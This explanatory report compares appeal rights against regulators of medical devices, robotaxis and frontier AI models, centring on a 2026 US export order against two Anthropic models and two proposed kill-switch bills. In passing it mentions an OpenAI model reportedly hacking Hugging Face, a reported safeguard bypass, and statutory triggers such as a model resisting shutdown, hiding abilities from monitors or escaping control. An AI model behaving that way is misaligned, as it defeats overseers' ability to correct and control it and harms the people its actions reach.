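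Deadlines are stricter for device companies, which have 30 days to appeal a major decision, such as a refusal, and 60 days to appeal most others. The law lets a company appealing a major decision ask for a meeting, which should take place within 30 days. The company can also demand a written summary of the reasons for the decision. The FDA encourages companies to propose a compromise, such as dropping some of the listed deficiencies and sending the rest back to the reviewers.

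If the supervisors say no, the company can ask for a review by the Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel, which is where the Sedasys dispute was heading. Unlike an ordinary advisory panel, it hears the company and the device centre as opposing sides, and its chair writes a report that records any dissent. The head of the device centre or the FDA commissioner still makes the final decision. The panel won't hear complaints that reviewers were biased, or disputes about what the law means.

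Appeals are as rare for devices as for drugs. Golden reports that the device centre received about 20 appeals a year between 2005 and 2016, while in 2016 it received more than 3,400 applications of the two main types. Golden gives no success rate for the appeals.

A recent case shows how fast the process can be. HeartBeam makes a credit-card-sized device that records the heart's electrical signals at home. Its software converts the recording into the 12-lead trace that doctors normally get by attaching electrodes to the patient. In November 2025 the FDA found the software "not substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, so HeartBeam couldn't sell it. The company said its trial had met the agreed goals and that labelling changes could address the remaining concerns. It appealed and won in just over two weeks, against an official timeline of 60 days, according to Fierce Biotech's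 *HeartBeam swells on turning FDA rejection into ECG clearance*.

HeartBeam's software may not count as AI under every definition, but an AI product of the same kind would go through the same procedure. The appeal was probably quick because the two sides were already close to agreement. The FDA had cleared the underlying technology a year earlier and had signalled that it was willing to find a solution. A dispute about whether a model is dangerous at all would be much harder to settle by rewording a label.

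### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some high-risk AI systems to have a certificate from a notified body before they go on sale. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to check products against EU rules.

Only some of the AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk need a certificate from a notified body. AI that is part of a product such as a medical device or a lift needs one if the law on that product already requires an outside check. Among the other high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need one, mainly when their maker has not fully applied official technical standards. Companies that sell AI for hiring, education or credit scoring check their own systems, so no one can refuse them a certificate, although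 national authorities can act against them later.

Under the Act, the requirements for these systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

Article 44 of the EU AI Act says that an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies "shall be available". It doesn't say who hears the appeal, how long it may take or whether the reviewer can issue the certificate. The Commission's first draft required member states to provide the procedure and opened it to anyone with a legitimate interest in the decision, but the final text drops both provisions. The first appeal will probably go to the notified body itself, because international standards already require certification bodies to have an appeals process run by people who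 took no part in the original decision. After that, a company may be able to go to a national authority or court, depending on the country.

A company could also try a different notified body, which isn't possible with the FDA. The Act makes this harder by requiring applicants to declare that they haven't filed the same application with another body, and by requiring notified bodies to tell one another about the certificates they refuse. Neither rule stops a company from applying elsewhere after a refusal, but the second body will know about the first one's decision. This is a sensible compromise. A fresh assessment is a useful check on a mistaken refusal, but notified bodies earn fees from the companies they assess, and a company that could shop around in secret would eventually find a lenient one.

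The Act also covers a kind of refusal that has no parallel in drug regulation. If a notified body refuses a system because of its training data, it must explain specifically what was wrong with the data, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again. Retraining changes the product, so a developer that thinks its data were adequate has good reason to appeal first.

### When the European Commission restricts a model

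General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't need approval under the AI Act. But Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are effectively restriction orders, since the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

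Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider whose model poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Many disputes will probably end this way, as the Sedasys dispute did.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU law already gives sellers of ordinary products. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Ten working days is very little time to rebut a technical evaluation of a large model, though a provider that has been through a structured dialogue will already know most of the arguments.

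A provider that still disagrees can go to the EU's General Court, normally within about two months. The judges would review the legality of the restriction, as they do for a refused medicine, and it would stay in force unless they suspended it. The word "request" could make the restriction harder to challenge, because the court can annul only acts with binding legal effects. A request backed by a large fine probably qualifies, but no court has ruled on it. Judges have more power over a fine, which they can cancel, reduce or increase, than over a decision to take a model off the market, which they can only uphold or annul.

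A provider that objects to having its model classed as a systemic risk has a separate route under the Act. It can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but no sooner than six months after the decision and only for reasons that have arisen since. By then the provider may well have released a newer model.

### Permits for self-driving vehicles

In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars, and a second one from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. If the DMV refuses or suspends a permit, the company can demand a hearing. But the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, in which case the hearing comes afterwards.

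On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended the driverless car permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV's main reasons for the suspension were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

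The second reason depended on a disputed fact. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play it, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had told the officials about the dragging. A hearing is well suited to settling a dispute like this, but it could not have done much about the first reason, because Cruise still had to fix the software that made the car pull over.

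Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. The DMV set no end date and told the company what it had to do to get its permits back. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Even a quick win at a hearing might not have saved the business, since the company had also lost the trust of other regulators. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators.

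California is also unusual in letting opponents contest an approval. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city, which had complained that robotaxis blocked fire engines, asked the commission to reconsider.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles as self-driving and later suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that is fined or ordered to fix a problem can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that hears appeals against many government decisions. The Act leaves much of the authorisation procedure to regulations, and the government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. If a company cannot appeal a refusal to the tribunal, it can still ask the High Court to review whether the refusal was lawful.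 A company may therefore end up with a stronger right to contest a fine than a refusal to authorise its vehicles.

### Registration in China

China comes closest to requiring approval for chatbots themselves. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and submits test results, including results on how the model handles politically sensitive questions. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

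Although the government calls this process a filing, a company can't lawfully launch a covered service without it. The CAC publishes lists of the services it has registered but not of those it has turned away. A company with a weak application is more likely to get questions and requests for changes than a formal refusal. This leaves it worse off than a drug company with a complete response letter, because it may have neither a decision nor reasons to challenge. An older rule on registering algorithms sets a limit of 30 working days and requires reasons if the paperwork is incomplete, but it wasn't written for the longer assessment that chatbots go through.

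On paper, China's Administrative Reconsideration Law lets companies challenge many official decisions, or an agency's failure to act, usually within 60 days. The reviewer can consider a decision's merits as well as its legality. But the CAC itself reviews challenges to decisions by its national office. After reconsideration, a company can go to court. A company complaining that the agency failed to act must request reconsideration before it can sue.

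It isn't clear that any of this works for a withheld registration. The CAC could argue that a filing is not a licence and that it has refused nothing. It is an office of the Communist Party as well as a government agency, which makes courts less likely to confront it. No AI company is publicly known to have challenged a withheld registration. A company has far more to gain from making the changes the CAC wants than from winning a case against it, because the CAC will also judge the company's next model and can order changes to its existing services.

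## What recourse did developers have when the US restricted frontier models in 2026?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got its two most powerful models back on sale by negotiating with the government. The order against them lasted 18 days. Anthropic could probably have appealed within the Commerce Department, and it could have sued. But the appeal would have gone to a subordinate of the official who signed the order, and US law leaves judges little room to review export controls. OpenAI held back a model the same month at the government's request, so it had no order to appeal.

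### Eighteen days in June

Unlike China, the US does not make companies register a chatbot before launch. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models that were already in use.

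| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs the executive order |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires export licences for both models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
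| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The June 12 order, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the US and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis from the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

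### What the two sides said

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. On this account, the weakness was grave and the export control was a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's.

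Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

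In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the weakness as narrow and said that other public models had the same capability. It argued that applying such a standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

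Both sides accepted that someone had found a way past the safeguards. They disagreed about how much harm it could do and whether a limited weakness justified taking a model away from all its users. An independent reviewer could have helped assess the harm by running the same tests on rival models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models matched the results. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but the government has not published an evaluation that disputes it.

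Outside reporting gives some support to the government's claim that Anthropic refused to act voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5. If so, Anthropic had some warning before the order, though a request to withdraw a product is not the same as a chance to answer the evidence against it.

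### An "is informed" letter and its legal grounds

An "is informed" letter is a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about selling chips to China. The letters are an established tool, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

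Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in listed countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order covered foreigners from every country, including US allies. The government could argue that foreign agents can open an account from anywhere, but that seems a weaker reason for barring Anthropic's own Canadian or British engineers.

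The other ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). It allows interim controls and expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked about the evidence, Anthropic's chance to fix the problem and the criteria for lifting the order. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

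Both grounds also depend on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* leans against the government's position, arguing that a user sees only the model's answers and never its code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein thinks dangerous answers might also count as controlled technology, and calls the government's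 authority plausible. A court deciding the question afresh could have gone either way.

### What a judge could have reviewed

In most disputes with a US agency, a company can use the Administrative Procedure Act to have a court review whether the agency acted lawfully. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from that review, so Anthropic could not have used it to argue that Commerce had ignored its test results.

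A company can still claim that the government exceeded its legal authority, but this claim rarely succeeds. Katsas (2022) explained the test for the D.C. Circuit in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, quoting an earlier decision that compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over forced labour. The company argued that the relevant provision allowed blacklisting for security threats such as weapons and terrorism, and did not mention human rights. The court replied that a plausible reading of the statute wasn't enough. The company had to show that the agency had violated a clear and mandatory command, and judges give agencies extra latitude on national security.

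On that test, Anthropic's complaint that the order reached beyond the listed countries would have been weak, because the list is in a regulation and Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support this kind of claim at all. The missing public comment period would have been a better argument, since Congress required one in the statute. But Commerce could have pointed to a catch-all power in the same act to take other necessary actions, which had helped it win the textile case. The argument about remote access might have failed because, even if Commerce had misread the law, it might not have misread it badly enough.

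The Supreme Court's decision to end *Chevron* deference would probably not have changed this, because it rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply here.

Anthropic could also have brought constitutional claims. It could have argued that the government denied it due process by acting without notice or a chance to respond, although courts often let officials act first in an emergency if a hearing follows promptly. It could also have argued that the government issued the order to punish it for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, which would have helped the retaliation claim. The reported weakness in Fable 5 would have hurt that claim, because it gave the government a separate reason to act. If the government's evidence was classified, officials could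 have shown it to the judge without showing it to Anthropic.

### The appeal inside Commerce

Export rules also provide an internal appeal. Under *Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, anyone directly and adversely affected by a BIS action has 45 days to appeal, so Anthropic had until July 27. The rules exclude several kinds of decision, such as those on removing a company from the export blacklist, but not "is informed" letters. Anthropic could therefore probably have appealed, although Commerce might have argued that a letter signed by the secretary was not a BIS action.

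The appeal would have gone to Kessler, as under secretary in charge of BIS, or to someone he chose. Unlike a senior FDA official hearing an appeal, Kessler would have had to overrule his own boss, Lutnick, to grant it.

The procedure has some advantages over the FDA's. The company can submit new material, so Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models. The under secretary must also give written reasons, from which Anthropic might have learned more than it did from the original letter. But he can refuse a hearing, need only decide "within a reasonable time", and his decision is final. The order remains in force during the appeal unless he grants a stay, which Anthropic needed most because both models were switched off.

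Applying for a licence was also unlikely to succeed, because officials start with a presumption of refusal under the military intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

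Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which US sanctions law exempts from government bans. According to the Harvard essay, the export regulations lack this exemption. But the emerging-technology section that Lutnick cited incorporates the same exemption, so Legion's argument had at least some basis in the text. It is harder to say whether a model that writes new answers on request is comparable to a book or film.

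Legion dropped the case after access returned, and no judge ruled on the legal questions. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Almost anyone who sued over a short-lived order would face the same problem, because the government can end the case by lifting the order and keep its interpretation of the law for future orders.

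### The settlement

Commerce first relaxed the order on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, and Anthropic's foreign employees could use the model again. This makes sense if the government was worried about unknown users, since it could check a list of organisations but not the whole public.

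Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers bore part of the burden of the settlement. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that description is accurate, it is unclear why the old safeguards justified a worldwide order.

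Anthropic's promises went well beyond fixing one weakness. When Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, he listed three commitments from the company: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

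Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that his letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had just represented a customer against the government, but its description is easy to check against the letter.

Eisai also settled its dispute over lecanemab, but while its case was before an independent tribunal that could have approved the drug. Anthropic had no comparable reviewer. Its bargaining power came more from the government's wish to avoid a long ban, which Rozenshtein thought could shake confidence in the US AI industry. Anthropic was under pressure too, because it was preparing to go public. A smaller developer would have had less bargaining power.

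### OpenAI and the request it accepted

On the day Commerce partly relaxed its order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but said it was limiting access at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

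OpenAI had nothing to appeal because, legally, it had limited its own product. No official had to cite a statute or give written reasons, and no appeal deadline started. Drug companies are in a similar position when the FDA advises them on trials.

It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. The company presented the limited launch as the strongest path to wider release, and it may have agreed with the government's concerns. But Commerce had stopped Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path. The Center for American Progress concludes that the US now effectively has a licensing system.

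The informal route had advantages for OpenAI. Some customers could use GPT-5.6 from the first day, and the rest waited only 12 days. A formal appeal would almost certainly have taken longer. But that speed depended on the government's goodwill, and OpenAI would have had no clear way to force a decision if officials had kept asking it to wait.

### How courts treated the Pentagon's security judgement

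Anthropic did go to court over an earlier dispute. Its contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

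The designation excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them, but Anthropic could still sell to the public. Even so, it is the best guide to how judges might have treated the June order, because it involved the same company and another disputed security judgement. Anthropic had a clearer route to court than it did with the June order, since the procurement law behind the designation lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit directly.

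On September 25, about three weeks after the 180 days had ended, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. It accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and had earlier written the export-control ruling in the textile case.

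A federal court in California ruled differently on a parallel designation under another law. It temporarily blocked the sanctions, then found in August that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, had made the same argument. It described the June export controls as a continuation of the government's campaign.

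The two rulings involve different statutes, so both could be right. But together they suggest that a developer has a better chance of showing that officials had an improper motive than of persuading judges that a product is safe. That helps a company with a public quarrel and a record of angry statements, but not one whose model officials have misjudged in good faith, which is the more common problem in drug regulation.

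On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

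### The framework nobody can read

The June executive order gave security officials 60 days to design a classified process for deciding which models the voluntary framework covers. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details, but the administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

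It makes sense to keep some of the tests secret, because a published test of cyberattack skills could help attackers, and developers might train their models to pass it. But the government could still say who makes the decision, how long it takes and whether a developer can see and answer the findings, without revealing any test questions. Until it does, a developer can't tell whether the framework offers any recourse.

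Kessler expects the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, though he told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would give restriction orders a basis in statute.

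## What appeal rights do proposed US laws for frontier AI contain?

In July 2026 members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government suspend a frontier model and let its developer contest the order. Neither bill requires approval before release. Both provide for restriction orders like the one Commerce issued against Anthropic in June, but with fixed deadlines for reviewing them. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives the developer a hearing but bars most court challenges until the government issues a final order, which can take 45 days. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets the developer go to court much sooner but sets no end date for an order. A Senate bill from 2024 came closer to requiring approval.

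### When the FRONTIER Act allows an order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

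The power covers any developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue, and extends to models a company uses only internally. The secretary can limit an order to particular users or uses, but even a narrow order can lead a developer to close a whole service if it can't tell which users the order covers, as happened in June.

Anthropic mainly argued that month that other public models had the same capability. The bill is ambiguous about whether that would matter. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to favour a developer whose rivals already offer the same help. But a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information covers only information that people can get from a source other than a general-purpose model. Commerce could use that wording to argue that a rival's chatbot doesn't count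 as a public source.

### The provisional order and the hearing

The secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing the order, the secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the secretary must explain in writing why there was no time and, promptly after issuing the order, give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

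The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the conduct that creates the risk and any fix that would be enough, and state the criteria for lifting the order. Anthropic said the June letter contained no details of the security concern.

The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. Commerce must give the developer all the information the secretary relied on, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in the federal rules on suspending contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Commerce might therefore win without showing that its account was more likely than not true.

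The duty to disclose may be harder for the government to meet. The bill lets the secretary redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex, but the hearing clause has no exception for secret material. If Commerce relied on intelligence reports, it would have to share them, leave them out of its case or argue that other secrecy laws still applied.

The secretary may appoint someone to conduct the hearing but remains responsible for the decision, so the developer is asking the official who issued the order to withdraw it. An FDA appeal at least goes to someone more senior than the official who signed the refusal.

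### How long an order can last

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer has requested a hearing, it can lapse sooner, because the secretary then has at most seven days after the decision to issue a final order. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must issue the final order before the provisional one lapses and include a written finding that the risk exists. If the developer waits until day 10 to request a hearing and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order.

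The commerce secretary can't issue a final order while a hearing request is undecided. If Commerce misses its deadline and has not decided by day 45, the provisional order's restrictions end, and Commerce can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. Delay therefore eventually helps the developer, whereas in the drug cases it usually helped the regulator.

A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but must make a new finding each time based on the current facts. Together, the first final order and the provisional order before it can keep a model off the market for 135 days before Commerce has to review the evidence again. The bill provides no new hearing at renewal.

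The developer can also apply at any time for the secretary to rescind the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The secretary must rescind it if the developer has met the criteria stated in the order or the risk is no longer imminent. A developer that retrains its model to fix the fault would probably need this procedure, because an order normally covers modified versions of the model. It also normally covers new models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs.

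### What the courts could do

No court may review or suspend a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The developer can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment.

The district court can overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. This is the usual deferential test for US agency decisions. It still allows more review than Anthropic could get in June, when export law excluded this kind.

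Suing doesn't suspend the order, and getting a judge to suspend it would be unusually hard. Courts normally consider whether a challenger is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm while waiting. The bill lets a court suspend a final order only if it finds the order unlawful, so a developer would almost have to win its case to get temporary relief. The bill also bars courts from re-examining a final order's validity in an enforcement case, so a developer can't ignore the order and challenge it later. Penalties are up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations carry up to 10 years in prison.

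Without waiting for a final order, a developer can claim that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It could argue at once, for example, that the procedure denies due process. Because the wording is narrow, it might have more trouble arguing that the secretary issued a particular order to punish it for its speech, the kind of claim that Anthropic won in California against the Pentagon's sanctions. A judge might hear that claim anyway, because courts usually require very clear wording before concluding that Congress has shut out a constitutional claim.

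### The exclusive route

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. If officials used another route, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue to block it, apparently without waiting for a final order, and so could get to court sooner than it could against a proper provisional order.

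This clause would make it harder for Commerce to repeat its June action, but might not prevent a repeat, depending on the government's reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models, which Commerce could say was separate from catastrophic risk. But the clause applies even if catastrophic risk is only a "substantial part" of the reason, which would let a judge examine whether the official explanation was complete.

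The clause might also cover informal pressure, since it refers to any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. But a developer that wants the government's goodwill, as OpenAI did in June, is unlikely to sue.

Because the clause puts all the power in one department, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have to persuade the commerce secretary to act if either found an urgent danger first. The clause also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives similar powers to Homeland Security and does not mention section 8. If Congress passed both bills as written, the courts might have to decide which one prevailed.

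### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors H.R. 9917, which became public in July after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

The FRONTIER Act covers risks that may not yet have caused harm. The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Such incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended model conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The weakness reported in Fable 5 probably would not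 have qualified, because people had found a way past its safeguards but the model had not escaped control or caused damage on that scale.

The bill initially covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used computing power costing more than $100 million. Homeland Security would update these definitions by rule. The department's order must be proportionate to the incident and can range from suspending one account to shutting down the system.

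The developer has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider the order. The secretary has five days to answer, during which the order stays in force, and no answer counts as a denial. The developer also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it, whether or not the developer has asked for reconsideration.

Treating silence as a denial can help the developer. Courts often decline to hear a case while an agency is still reconsidering its decision, so without this rule an agency could delay a lawsuit by not replying. Under this bill, a developer would know within a week whether it had to rely on the court.

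The bill does less to help the developer make its case during that week. It provides no hearing, no right to see the evidence and no warning before the order, and it doesn't say who bears the burden of proof. It requires the secretary to report the reasons for an order to Congress but not to the developer. Ordinary administrative law would fill some of these gaps once the case reached court, because judges expect an agency to explain its decision.

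The order also has no expiry date. If the developer loses its request for reconsideration and doesn't persuade the court, the restrictions last until Homeland Security lifts them. The bill has no procedure for asking the department to lift an order after the developer has fixed the problem. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

### An 18-day shutdown under each bill

An 18-day shutdown like the one in June would fit the two timetables as follows, counting from the day the order takes effect:

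| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | The developer can request a hearing and apply for rescission | The developer can ask for reconsideration and petition the D.C. Circuit |
| 2 | | Last day to ask for reconsideration |
| 7 | | Last day for an answer, after which silence is a denial |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | |
| 14 | Answer due if the developer applied for rescission on day 0 | |
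| **18** | **The shutdown ends** | **The shutdown ends** |
| 30 to 40 | Hearing decision due, depending on the date of the request | |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses at the latest | |
| 60 | | Last day to petition the D.C. Circuit |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the shutdown would have ended at least 12 days before the secretary's deadline for deciding the hearing. The secretary could decide earlier, but the developer couldn't require it. The developer's best chance of a quick answer would be to apply for rescission. If Anthropic had been able to apply on June 12, an answer would have been due by June 26, the day Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again.

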